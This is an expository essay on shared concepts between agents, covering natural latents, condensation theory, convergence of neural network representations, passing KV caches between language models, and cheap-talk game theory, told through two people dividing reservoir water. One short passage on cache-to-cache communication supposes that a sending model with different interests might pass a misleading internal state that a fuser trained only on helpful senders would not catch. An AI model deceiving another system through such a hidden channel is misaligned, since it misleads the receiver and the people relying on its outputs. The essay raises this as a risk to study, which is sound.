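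The pixel game doesn't contradict Theorem 1. If the starting colours are random and independent, the pixels have nothing in common for a latent to explain. "Top half" describes what an agent wants to do to the board, rather than a pattern already in it. One reader suggested putting both agents on the same board, so that each would have to learn the other's regions to predict how the pixels will change. Alice and Bob are in a similar position, since each has to predict what the other will do with the water.

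The argument from the senses is stronger, because the theorem assumes that both agents have the same observables. *Condensation and Relevance* points out that theories of shared concepts depend heavily on this assumption. Agents must agree that the variables exist, although they need not agree about their values or even be able to observe them directly. If Bob's farm had no gauge and he judged the season by the colour of his crops, he and Alice would have to find another pair of variables before she could apply the theorem.

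### Many concepts at once

Alice and Bob need more than one shared concept, and their concepts apply to different parts of the valley. Suppose a mill near the farm also has a gauge, and all three gauges are always accurate. Each gauge shows the season and whether the ground beneath it is hard or soft. The farm and mill gauges also show whether the valley had a storm. The season, the storm and the three ground readings are independent and carry 1 bit each.

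These gauges have no natural latent over all three sites. The season is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because the storm still correlates the readings at the farm and the mill. The season and the storm together mediate, but the storm can't be determined from the gauge at the dam. Only the weaker form of redundancy holds, in which any two of the three gauges determine both the season and the storm.

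Condensation, a theory that Sam Eisenstat set out in 2025, handles cases like this by giving each latent a scope, the set of observables it contributes to. A review of his paper, *Condensation*, explains the idea with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and the clerks keep the answers in notebooks tagged with questions. For each visitor, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is for clerks to carry as little text as possible. A notebook on differential equations should be tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, so that the clerk doesn't carry two copies of the same material for a visitor who asks about both.

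In the probabilistic theory, a latent Y_A has the set A as its scope, and the latents whose scopes include an observable must together determine it. The conditioned score for a set of observables B measures the cost of answering a question about B:

score(B) = sum of H(Y_A | latents with larger scopes that contain A), over every A that overlaps B

The conditional entropies reflect the fact that a clerk who fetches a specialized notebook will already have the more general ones, so the specialized one needn't repeat them. The score can never be lower than H(X_B), the entropy of the observables in B. The table compares three ways of organizing the readings from the valley:

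| How the information is organized | Dam | Farm | Farm and mill | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate latent for each gauge | 2 bits | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| One latent containing everything | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Season for all three, storm for farm and mill, ground for each | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Lowest possible score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A condensation is perfect when its score is the lowest possible for every set of observables, as in the third row. Giving the right concept the wrong scope also raises the score. In an example from the essay *Elementary Condensation*, three words share a topic. Limiting the topic's scope to the second and third words adds one bit to the score for every question about the first word together with another.

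By Theorem 5.10 of Eisenstat's paper, a condensation is perfect if and only if it meets two conditions. First, each observable in a latent's scope must determine that latent on its own (redundancy within the scope). Second, the latents must form a Bayesian network, a diagram of direct dependencies between variables, where each latent's parents have larger scopes that contain its own. As a result, the latents behind the farm's gauge and those behind the mill's are independent given the latents that contribute to both, which is a form of mediation.

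By Theorem 5.15, two agents with perfect condensations of the same observables have corresponding concepts, though not always latent by latent. Suppose that instead of a latent for storms, Bob has one for whether the weather is typical, meaning a storm in a wet season or calm in a dry one. Alice's "storm" and Bob's "typical" are both worth 1 bit and both apply to the farm and the mill, but knowing one doesn't help predict the other, which remains a fair coin toss. Given the season, each determines the other. The theorem matches each latent together with all the latents of larger scope above it, so Alice's storm and season correspond to Bob's typicality and season.

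The farm and the mill show why. Bob's latents that contribute to the farm determine the farm's gauge, which determines Alice's pair. The same is true of the mill. Bob's latents for the farm and those for the mill are independent given the ones they share, so the shared ones, his season and typicality, must determine Alice's pair, just as a mediator determines a redundant latent in Theorem 1. *Elementary Condensation* uses the score to compare methods of extracting concepts from small language models, but it doesn't test whether two well-scoring sets of latents agree.

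Theorem 6.8 is an objectivity theorem for imperfect condensations. It bounds how much uncertainty a chosen set of Bob's latents leaves about one of Alice's concepts. Leaving out a latent with scope C raises the bound by the number of bits of uncertainty about Alice's concept that remain after seeing only the observables outside C. We can count those observables as seen because Bob's other latents already determine them. Any departure from the Bayesian network raises the bound further. For Alice's storm and season, leaving out Bob's ground reading at the farm adds nothing, because the mill still reveals both. If we leave out his typicality, only the dam remains, and the bound rises by the 1 bit for the storm. When the latents are imperfect, some of the information in Alice's concept may have leaked into Bob's neighbouring concepts, and we can include those to get a smaller bound.

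A natural latent L gives the simplest kind of condensation, in which L's scope is all the observables and each observable also has its own latent, a copy of itself. For any set of observables, the score then exceeds the minimum by at most m + r, the sum of L's mediation and redundancy errors. For the original two fallible gauges, with the season as L, the excess is 0.081 bits for either gauge alone and 0.021 bits for both together. No scope is larger than the full set, so the match includes no latents above L. In the exact case, any two natural latents over the same observables are therefore equivalent by Theorem 5.15.

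Part of this works in reverse. Given a good condensation and any group of observables, the latents that contribute to more than one member of the group together form a weak natural latent over it. For the farm and the mill, those latents are the season and the storm. Either gauge determines both latents, so together they also form a natural latent in the full sense.

### One concept against several

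Perfect condensation is as fragile as an exact natural latent, since it requires single observables to determine the latents exactly. Eisenstat proposed a looser condition, almost perfect condensation, in which a large enough sample of the observables in a latent's scope need only nearly determine it, much as 500 rolls nearly determine the rounded bias of a die. The network condition needs to hold only approximately, and no observable may depend on too many latents. Two such condensations should match one to one if the scopes of any two latents in the same condensation differ by many observables. Otherwise, we can conclude only that a small set of one agent's latents determines each latent of the other.

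His example of the weaker match is a random walk, which we can take to be the water level behind the dam. Suppose the level is equally likely to rise or fall by 1 cm each day for 1,024 days. Alice summarizes the record by the level on day 512, then the levels on a day near the middle of each half, and so on down to single days. Given the level on any day, the levels before it are independent of the levels after it, so her latents satisfy the network condition exactly. Bob's latents also satisfy it if he divides the record at different days, and neither choice of days is more correct.

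Suppose Bob divides first at day 400, then divides the later part at day 700, and continues with days 550, 480 and 515. He has no latent for the level on day 512, but he can estimate it from day 400 alone with a typical error of 10.6 cm. The error falls to 8.4 cm when he adds day 700, 5.3 cm with day 550, 4.2 cm with day 480 and 1.7 cm with day 515. The estimate then depends only on days 480 and 515, the nearest on each side. Two of Bob's finer latents together can therefore closely approximate one of Alice's, and they do so better than any single latent of his.

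Suppose Alice and Bob rely on one term, "high water", which Alice uses when the level on day 512 is above its starting point. If Bob applies the term using only his level on day 400, he will disagree with her about 15% of the time. If he also uses days 480 and 515, that falls to about 2%. His use of the term then depends on several of his concepts, and how often he agrees with Alice depends on how many of them he consults. They could avoid the problem by looking up day 512 in the record, since the level on a given day is an observable. They have no such record of a latent like the season. If Bob said "typical weather", he would also have to tell Alice the season before she could work out whether there had been a storm.

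## Whether trained AI systems share concepts in practice

We could write down Alice and Bob's models in full, but neural networks are a harder test because nobody designs their concepts by hand. Researchers can train two networks separately, give both the same inputs and compare their representations. A representation is the list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a network computes from an input and uses in its later stages. The 40th number in one network's list need not correspond to the 40th in the other's, so comparing the lists number by number is pointless. Most researchers therefore compare relations among inputs. If one network gives similar representations to photographs of a heron and a stork, but a very different one to a photograph of a lorry, they check whether the other network does too.

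### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, photographs and captions are two kinds of shadow, and a network trained on either would end up modelling the events behind both.

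They measured how similar two networks are by comparing lists of nearest neighbours. For each item in a collection, they listed the 10 other items that the first network places closest to it, did the same for the second network, and counted the items on both lists. The item's score is the shared fraction of the list, so 3 shared items give a score of 0.3. The average score over all items is 1 if the two lists match for every item, and just under 0.01 for two unrelated networks and a collection of 1,024 items.

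Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones differed more. They then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. For each picture and its caption, they listed the 10 other pairs that each model represented most similarly and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was larger for language models that were better at predicting text, but the highest score was only 0.16, which means the lists shared fewer than 2 items on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest of the gap was noise or a real difference.

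Huh and colleagues mainly explained convergence by arguing that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few. Wentworth similarly predicted that agents would converge if they needed general-purpose abilities. Huh and colleagues also acknowledged a less interesting cause, which is that AI researchers favour similar designs and often try to imitate human performance.

Huh and colleagues proved convergence for an idealized world in which every observation corresponds to exactly one event. The reservoir doesn't meet that condition, because a gauge can read "wet" in either season. Pictures and captions don't meet it either, because a photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" and a caption can't describe everything visible in an eclipse. They suggested that two networks can align only as far as their inputs carry the same information. In a preliminary test, more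 detailed captions did produce higher alignment scores.

### How much similarity remains after correction

Some of the early evidence came from a different measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once and also runs from 0 to 1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA rises with the size of the networks even when they have nothing in common. The longer lists of numbers in larger networks raise the score by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks have more chances to score high by luck.

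To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data, pairing each picture with a random caption, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They counted only the similarity above a threshold that shuffled data would rarely exceed. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that better models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on how close.

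Training may make language models less alike by some measures. According to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), the CKA (a measure of representational similarity) between language models was 0.864 with random initial weights and 0.612 after training. The random models hadn't learned anything, so much of the raw similarity must come from their common architecture.

Neighbour overlap has a different weakness. In a collection of 1,024 items, a picture's nearest neighbour may have little to do with it because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the share of neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. The overlap between models with the same kind of input changed much less. A vision model might now match a picture of a car to another car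 in the same pose, while a language model might match the picture's caption to one about the same make, so both find sensible neighbours but not the same ones.

The overlap stayed stable as the collection grew when Koepke and colleagues always counted the nearest 1% as neighbours. The models therefore agree about broad categories and disagree about finer distinctions within them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that 10 neighbours cover a much smaller region when the collection is larger, so at least part of the collapse in overlap comes from a stricter test. On either reading, Alice and Bob might agree on "wet season" in a contract and still have no common meaning for "exceptionally wet season".

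The 2026 studies also reach different conclusions about whether the similarity extends beyond small neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all the items in each network's representation with the shortest possible set of connections (a minimum spanning tree) and counted the links that two trees shared. All 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain, and larger models generally shared more. The paper then gave less credit to a shared link when its length differed between the two networks. When a 1% difference in length removed about 63% of a link's credit, the average score fell to 5.5% of its original value, and the increase with model size flattened.

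Shi and colleagues questioned how much the trees add, because a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared on the pairs they studied. They also found a problem with the correction by shuffling, because the chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the largest chance level can grow faster with model size than the score itself. In one family of language models, correcting the best score over all layers turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When they fixed the layers in advance, the trend in corrected CKA kept its sign. It is therefore still unsettled whether larger models agree on the overall layout of their representations, but there is good evidence that they agree on coarse neighbourhoods.

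### Networks with different viewpoints

Pictures and captions differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why two networks disagree about them. In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied only the viewpoint. They trained one network on photographs of toys taken from one angle and another on photographs taken from an angle 160 degrees away. The networks exchanged nothing during training. Each was a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns by predicting its own representation of a hidden part of an image from the visible part, without reproducing the pixels.

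They then took pairs of photographs showing the same toy in the same lighting, and fitted a linear map (a 384 by 384 matrix) from one network's representation to the other's. They tested the map on toys not used to fit it, and measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in one representation that the translated version of the other accounts for. They repeated the experiment with photographs from cameras facing different ways on the same car, and with toy photographs with scrambled contents.

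| What the two networks saw | R² | Shared neighbours out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Toys from angles 160 degrees apart | 0.891 | 7.3 |
| Street scenes, front and rear cameras | 0.852 | 6.6 |
| Street scenes, front and side cameras | 0.838 | 6.4 |
| Toys, with patches of each image shuffled | 0.720 | 3.1 |
| Toys, with all pixels shuffled | 0.616 | 1.4 |

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem establishes that a translation exists but gives no method for finding it. Social-JEPA illustrates one way to look for it. Alice and Bob could fit a map between their models using records of past seasons, provided they matched the seasons correctly. R² fell from 0.891 to 0.814 when Zhang and colleagues deliberately mismatched 10% of the pairs, and to 0.692 when they mismatched 30%.

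The result needs replication before anyone relies on it. An R² of 0.616 for shuffled pixels is high for images that no longer show a recognizable object, so part of the fit may come from simple properties such as brightness. The paper reports an R² of 0.873 for a comparison on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, in one table and 0.489 in another. A different training method reached 0.987 on the toys, which counts against the claim that JEPA's kind of prediction is what makes networks easy to translate. Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier on one network and used the map to move it to the other, where it scored 51.70%, only about two percentage points above the 49.59% it scored without translation. The appendix still contains instructions such as "Report all random seeds", and one of its tables is labeled "example template".

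### Similar geometry and shared concepts

Even a perfect replication would test only part of what a natural latent requires. If we treat the two photographs of a toy as X1 and X2, each network computes its representation from one of them. A good map between the representations means that nearly the same information can be computed from either photograph, which is approximately the redundancy condition. But the experiment doesn't test mediation. For example, the paired photographs had the same lighting, so if both networks ignored lighting, their representations could match perfectly and still not explain why one photograph is dark whenever the other is.

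R² is also an average, so it can be high even when a single concept is lost. Suppose Alice's representation contains 100 independent numbers that vary equally, and one of them records the season. If Bob's model reproduces the other 99 exactly and contains nothing about the season, R² is 0.99. Wentworth and Lorell's bound applies to one latent at a time, so a small error for the season latent would rule out this loss.

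Two systems can hold the same information even when their geometry differs. If Alice records a temperature and Bob records its cube, each can calculate the other's number exactly, but they will disagree about which pairs of days were equally far apart in temperature. Shi and colleagues proved that two runs of a simple linear network, trained on the same data to reproduce its inputs, can end with different distances because they started from different random weights. More data doesn't remove the difference, but an invertible linear map converts one representation into the other without losing information. In a second idealized model, two learners with different objectives ranked all distances in the same order, but the sizes of those distances differed. Several predictions failed when Shi and colleagues tested trained networks that didn't meet the theorems' assumptions, so these results are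 possibilities rather than a description of large models.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection to inferring concepts from correlations. It argues that the methods used to support the platonic hypothesis can't solve the disjunction problem. If a network enters the same internal state when it sees a horse and when it sees a cow on a dark night, correlations alone don't determine whether the state represents horses or "horses or cows on dark nights". Quine's translator faces a similar problem in deciding whether a word refers to rabbits or to their parts. Natural latents avoid part of this problem because they concern only whether one variable determines another, not what either represents.

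All of these comparisons were also made under conditions that favour shared concepts. The language models learned from overlapping collections of text, and most of the networks share an architecture. In the main Social-JEPA experiment, both networks had the same design and training objective and saw the same toys. Overlap falls between vision and language models, which suggests that agreement weakens as the inputs diverge. A reservoir operator and a farmer with separate records might have less in common than two networks from the same laboratory.

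### Passing internal states instead of text

If two models represent a situation in similar ways, one might be able to send its internal state directly to the other. Language models normally cooperate by writing text. As a model reads, it builds a key-value (KV) cache, a store of numbers for each word or word fragment, which it uses to generate the next one. Turning this state into text takes time and leaves some of it out.

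*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a way for two models to communicate without text. Both models read the input, and a small trained network, called a fuser, converts the sender's cache into the receiver's format and merges it with the receiver's own. Average accuracy was 6.4% to 14.2% higher than that of the individual models, and about 3.1% to 5.4% higher than when the models communicated by text. This method was also 2.5 times faster than text on average.

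The gains depend on training a translator for the particular models being connected. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) notes that Cache-to-Cache needs a separate fuser for each pair of models, and ten models make 45 pairs. The paper's own method avoids training by blending the two caches with a simple formula, but it works only when the caches have the same shape. According to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), copies of one model can share caches directly, but different models generally need an alignment step first.

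Huh and colleagues predicted that once two representations were aligned, a simple function would be enough to translate between them. Results so far are mixed. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) reports that attempts to reuse one model's cache in another repeatedly fail without training. It also describes an exception, StateBridge, which aligns the final internal states of different models using a rotation that needs no training.

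Cache-to-Cache also translates position by position, so the first word's entry in one cache updates the first word's entry in the other. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) points out that this is restrictive when the models have different inputs, which is often the reason for using several models. Its method replaces the word-by-word translation with a fixed-size summary of the sender's whole cache. Alice and Bob would need something closer to this summary, since Alice has the dam's records and Bob has the farm's.

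It is also unclear how much the receiving model learns from the message. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* cites a controlled study by Wenzel (2026) in which communication through internal states matched text but never beat it. It also cites an audit by Zhang and Emu (2026), which found that overall accuracy doesn't show what the message contributed. A fuser might improve the receiver's answers mainly by adjusting the receiver's own cache. We could test this by sending the receiver the sender's state from an unrelated question. If accuracy stayed the same, the original message would have contributed nothing specific to the question.

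The two models in these experiments also share a goal. Training adjusts the fuser to make the receiver's answers more accurate, and the sender gains nothing from a wrong answer. If Bob's share of the water depended on what Alice believed about his fields, he might prefer to send a state that misled her. A fuser trained only with helpful senders would not have been trained to detect such a state.

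## Shared meaning and truthful speech

Alice and Bob have to talk before they can make a deal, so each must attach words to concepts that the other also has. Wentworth and Lorell's *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024) applies natural latents to the meanings of words. The essay treats a listener's understanding as a box that takes in words and outputs values of variables in the listener's world model. When Carol says in a story that the fox jumped, Alice's box sets a variable in her model to "jumped", and she updates the rest of her model to fit. Bob's box does the same in his model. If they agree about what Carol said, the two variables must carry roughly the same information.

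### Attaching words to concepts

Any function of the variables in a model is itself a variable, so in principle a word could mean almost anything. Wentworth and Lorell imagine a child who sees the world as a string of 1 million bits and treats every function of that string as a possible meaning. Even if each function had only two possible outputs, the child would need 2^1,000,000 bits of evidence to single one out, which would take more examples than there are atoms in the known universe. Children learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must choose from a far shorter list of meanings.

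One reader of the essay objected that the list could be enormous, as long as children and adults agree on which few meanings are likely. If Bob tells Alice to meet him on "the moon", she assumes he means Earth's moon, because both of them come from Earth. Whether the list is long or short, speaker and listener need a small set of concepts that both would consider.

Natural latents are good candidates for the meanings of words. There are few of them, because any two natural latents over the same observables carry the same information. A listener can also find them before hearing a word, and then only has to match words to values. Suppose Alice calls each season "wet" or "dry" according to her gauge, and Bob, who knows neither word, compares what she says with his own gauge. After one season, he has a 1.98% chance of swapping the two meanings, because that is how often the gauges disagree.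 If he uses the majority from three seasons, the chance falls to 0.12%.

Lorell tried the idea on a classic dataset of about 150 iris flowers, which gives the length and width of each flower's sepals and petals. He ran a standard clustering algorithm on it twice, from different starting points, with one run standing for Alice and the other for Bob. The algorithm sorts the flowers into groups and assumes that the four measurements vary independently within each group. The group label therefore mediates exactly between the measurements. For redundancy, the test used the weaker form and left out one measurement at a time. The table shows how many bits of information about the label are lost, on average, when one measurement is missing:

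| Missing measurement | Alice's run | Bob's run |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Sepal width | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Petal length | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| Petal width | 0.089 | 0.177 |

Before rounding, Alice's losses add up to 0.168 bits and Bob's to 0.246. Some flowers fall between groups, so each run also leaves 0.099 bits of uncertainty about its label even with all four measurements. Adding this amount for both runs to Alice's losses gives a bound of 0.366 bits on the uncertainty about her label once Bob's is known. The bound in the other direction is 0.444 bits. When Lorell compared the labels directly, he found 0.222 bits of uncertainty in each direction. Each label has an entropy of about 1.57 bits, close to that of three equally common groups, so knowing one label removes about 86% of the uncertainty about the other.

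The measured figure is below both bounds, but this doesn't confirm the theorem. The theorem assumes that the two runs make identical predictions, and their predictions about new flowers differ. Wentworth and Lorell say that they don't know how to allow for the difference and that their first attempt failed. The test was also easy, because both runs used the same algorithm on the same flowers.

Alice and Bob must also divide a flower into the same four measurements, and it isn't obvious why two minds would. Wentworth is usually willing to assume that agents agree about which things are close together in space and time, and he and Lorell try to explain everyday words on that basis. In a simulation of a moving teacup, the cup's shape stays the same. If the cup moves randomly for long enough, its shape is also the only thing that connects its early states with its late ones, so the shape should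 be a natural latent over time. The cup's path should also be a natural latent over its particles, since the path of one particle reveals the path of the rest. Wentworth and Lorell guess that nouns like "teacup" refer to clusters of similar shapes and verbs like "fall" to clusters of similar paths. They don't prove this or say which features of a shape an agent should use to form the clusters.

Pointing can be enough to settle on a category. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, a follow-up essay from July 2024, a customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". If he sorts drinks by colour and the bartender sorts them by strength, he might expect a blue drink and get a pink one. But suppose the drinks fall into groups, with a natural latent within each group and no connection between the groups. Only one division fits this description, so the two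 people will find the same categories if both look for it. The essay simplifies the problem by assuming that they see the same drinks, share background knowledge, and both want the customer to get what he expects. A bartender who earned more from a different drink could understand the order and still falsely claim to have run out.

### Understanding a claim and believing it

*Translating Neuralese* (2017) studies neural networks that learn to play cooperative games by sending each other lists of numbers that people can't read. It counts a network's message and an English phrase as translations of each other, with the same meaning, if a listener would draw the same conclusions about the speaker's situation from either.

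A translator who cares only about the listener's action might choose a different word from one who tries to convey true beliefs. Suppose one language has a word for each of three shapes, and the other can only describe a shape's number of sides as "few" or "many". The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. If the hexagon is large and the other many-sided shape is small, translating "hexagon" as "many" gives the listener the truest belief, but only "few" makes the listener pull the right lever. *Translating Neuralese* chooses to preserve beliefs, and proves that players lose only a limited amount of reward as long as the translation nearly does so. In a colour-naming game, a simulated human listener picked the right colour 86% of the time from the networks' translated messages and 83% from human messages. In a harder driving game, the listener identified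 the speaker's situation 57% of the time from translated messages, compared with 77% from human messages and 50% by chance.

This definition suits the games in the paper because both players receive the same reward. But if Bob said "dry" every season, whatever the state of his fields, the word would have no effect on Alice's beliefs, so by this definition it would mean nothing. Alice would still know what Bob was claiming, because otherwise she couldn't call the claim false.

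*Meaningful Talk* (2015) therefore divides communication into two steps. The listener first decodes the message, which requires a common language, and then decides whether to trust its literal meaning. Decoding may only partly succeed, and *Meaning in Communication Games* (2022) finds that predictions about what people will say are sensitive to how much of the language they share. A natural latent helps with decoding. Farrell (1993) considered the case in which decoding always succeeds, so even an unexpected message has a clear literal meaning and only its credibility limits communication.

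Bob's messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't itself change his payoff and they bind nobody. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) criticized economists for sometimes assuming that such messages lead people to efficient outcomes and at other times assuming that nobody should believe them. They thought both assumptions were wrong.

### What a biased speaker can convey

Bob has no reason to lie to Alice if they want exactly the same thing, and Alice has no reason to believe him if their interests are directly opposed. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed the cases in between. In its model, a sender (Bob) learns the value of something and sends a message to a receiver (Alice), who then chooses an action that affects them both.

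To apply the model at the reservoir, we can leave aside the 10 units of saved water and suppose that Alice makes one early release for Bob's fields. Only Bob knows how dry his soil is. They measure dryness from 0 to 1, every value is equally likely, and both use "dry" for anything above 0.5. Alice wants the release to equal the dryness, while Bob wants 0.1 more than that. Each agent's payoff falls with the square of the distance from the amount they want:

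Alice's payoff = −(release − dryness)²

Bob's payoff = −(release − dryness − 0.1)²

With these payoffs, Alice does best by releasing the average dryness she expects. If she takes Bob at his word, she releases 0.75 when he says "dry" and 0.25 when he says "not dry". Bob prefers whichever release is closer to what he wants, so he says "dry" whenever he wants more than 0.5, which is whenever dryness is above 0.4. In 1 season in 10, his soil's dryness is between 0.4 and 0.5 and he falsely says "dry", even though he and Alice agree exactly on what the word means.

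Once Alice realizes this, she takes "dry" to mean above 0.4 and releases 0.7, or 0.2 when Bob says "not dry". The midpoint between the two releases is now 0.45, so Bob starts saying "dry" at 0.35. As Alice keeps adjusting, his threshold falls to 0.325, then 0.3125, approaching 0.3.

We can find this limit directly. Let c be the threshold and b Bob's bias. Alice releases c/2 for "not dry" and (1 + c)/2 for "dry", the midpoints of the two ranges. The threshold is stable if Bob has no preference between the two releases when the dryness is exactly c. The amount he wants, c + b, must then lie halfway between them:

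c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

c = ½ − 2b

For a bias of 0.1, c is 0.3. When the dryness is 0.3, Bob wants a release of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both possible releases, 0.15 and 0.65. He can convey only whether the dryness is below or above 0.3. When the bias reaches 0.25, c falls to 0. Bob would say "dry" however dry his soil was, so Alice would learn nothing.

A smaller bias allows more categories. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, Wolitzky (2024) applies the same reasoning to every boundary and finds that each category must be 4b wider than the one below it. Three categories fit between 0 and 1 only if b is less than 1/12, so Bob can use at most two with a bias of 0.1.

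| Bob's bias | Most categories he can convey | Boundaries | Alice's typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

Bob can describe damp soil precisely but dry soil only vaguely, because he is tempted to exaggerate how dry it is. This result also depends on dryness varying continuously. If dryness could only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, Bob could report it exactly, because claiming one level too high would get him 0.15 too much water, while telling the truth would get him only 0.1 too little.

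Bob's bias hurts him too. With two categories, his average loss is 0.041 a season. If Alice could trust an exact report from him, his average loss would be 0.010, so he would be better off if he couldn't lie.

Besides the exchange with two categories, there is an equilibrium in which Bob speaks at random and Alice ignores him, since neither can do better given what the other does. A shared language can help here. Suppose Alice always releases 0.5, but Bob's soil is at 0, so he wants only 0.1. If he unexpectedly says that his soil is soaked, Alice understands him, and she has good reason to take him roughly at his word because his bias is towards more water. Wolitzky describes a test based on this idea, which rejects any equilibrium in which a sender with the lowest value would gain by revealing it. The two-category equilibrium passes because Bob gets 0.15 at a dryness of 0, which is closer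 to 0.1 than the 0 he would get by revealing his value. For payoffs like these, only the equilibrium with the most categories passes.

Talking for longer helps a little. Wolitzky describes a scheme by Krishna and Morgan for a bias of exactly 0.1. Bob first says whether the dryness is above 0.2. If he says it is, he and Alice hold a lottery that neither can rig. For example, each names a number from 0 to 8 at the same moment, and they divide the sum by 9. If the remainder is below 5, Bob goes on to say whether the dryness is above 0.4. Otherwise the conversation ends. At a dryness just under 0.2, Bob would like to claim more, but the lottery might then leave him with a release of 0.6, far more than he wants. By our calculation, the scheme reduces Alice's typical error only from 0.176 to 0.173.

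If Bob wanted as much water as possible whatever his soil was like, he couldn't credibly tell Alice anything about how much he needs. He might still be able to tell her which of two similar fields is drier, since his answer needn't change the total. In Wolitzky's example, a seller who wants to sell either of two goods raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 by truthfully saying which is better. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, because they require the sender to be exactly indifferent between the messages. If Bob cared slightly more about one field, he would always name that one.

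### Reasons to believe Bob

Evidence that Alice can check avoids most of these problems. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of research started by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose Bob wants as much water as possible but owns a soil probe whose readings he can't forge. If Alice releases 0.5 when he shows her nothing, he will show any reading above 0.5. The dryness readings he hides then average 0.25, so she reduces the release to 0.25, and he starts showing any reading above that. The process stops only when Alice treats a missing reading as 0 and Bob always shows his reading.

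This depends on Alice knowing that Bob has a reading to show. If the probe fails in half the seasons and she can't tell when, Bob can hide any reading below 0.41 and blame the probe. She could also check some of his claims against her own gauge, which is more useful once they have a contract that refers to that gauge.

Repeated dealing can make exact reports credible without a probe, provided that Alice sometimes finds out the truth later. The survey *Signaling Games* (2007) includes reputation among the economic applications of signalling. Suppose Alice believes Bob's exact reports until she catches him exaggerating, and then they go back to two categories for good. With a bias of 0.1, a successful lie raises his payoff by at most 0.010 once, while losing her trust lowers it by 0.031 in every later season. If she always finds out, Bob does better by being honest as long as he values each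 season at more than about a quarter of the one before it. If he values it at 90%, even a 4% chance of detection is enough. But a faulty measurement could make an honest report look like a lie, and Bob has no future trust to lose in their last season.

Bob could also make his message costly to send. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a firm asks job applicants how good they are. All of them would say they are good, so only a costly action could make the claim credible. Austen-Smith and Banks showed that a sender who can also burn money may have more equilibria available than one who can only talk, and Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (2005) builds on their work.

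At the reservoir, Alice could believe Bob's exact report if he destroyed something worth 0.2 times the dryness he reports, measured on the same scale as his payoff. If his soil is at 0.5, an honest report means destroying 0.10. Reporting 0.6 would get him exactly the release he wants, a gain of 0.01, but he would have to destroy another 0.02. Smaller exaggerations would also lose him more than he gained. But Bob would be better off keeping quiet, because he would destroy 0.1 a season on average, bringing his average loss to 0.110, compared with 0.093 if Alice learned nothing. If he paid the same amount to Alice instead, he would have the same reason to be honest, and the money wouldn't be wasted.

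## What a shared concept adds to a contract

A contract sets out who will do what in which circumstances. Alice and Bob might agree that Alice keeps 5 units of water in a wet season and releases them to Bob in a dry one. Either of them could use the 5 units in any season, so Alice gains 5 when the season counts as wet and Bob gains 5 when it counts as dry. They mean the same thing by "wet season", and each has a gauge that is right 99% of the time.

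Suppose each of them reports a reading at the end of the season, and nobody else can see the gauges. If honest readings differ, each is equally likely to be right, so Alice and Bob agree to split the water equally whenever their reports differ. With honest reports, that would happen in about 2 seasons in 100. But Alice gets more water by always reporting "wet". When Bob reports "dry", she keeps 2.5 units instead of none, and when he reports "wet", she keeps 5 instead of 2.5. For the same reason, Bob gets more by always reporting "dry". So they split the water equally every season, as if the contract didn't mention the weather.

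### What the parties know and what a court can check

Economists would say that the season is observable but not verifiable, because Alice and Bob can both tell what it was but a court can't. (This sense of "observable" is looser than the one used for natural latents, where the season is a latent and only the gauge readings are observables.) Hart and Moore (1988) point out in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* that the parties may be unable to describe the possible circumstances in enough detail for an outsider to verify later which one occurred. Their contract will then be incomplete, meaning that it doesn't depend on circumstances as fully as they would like.

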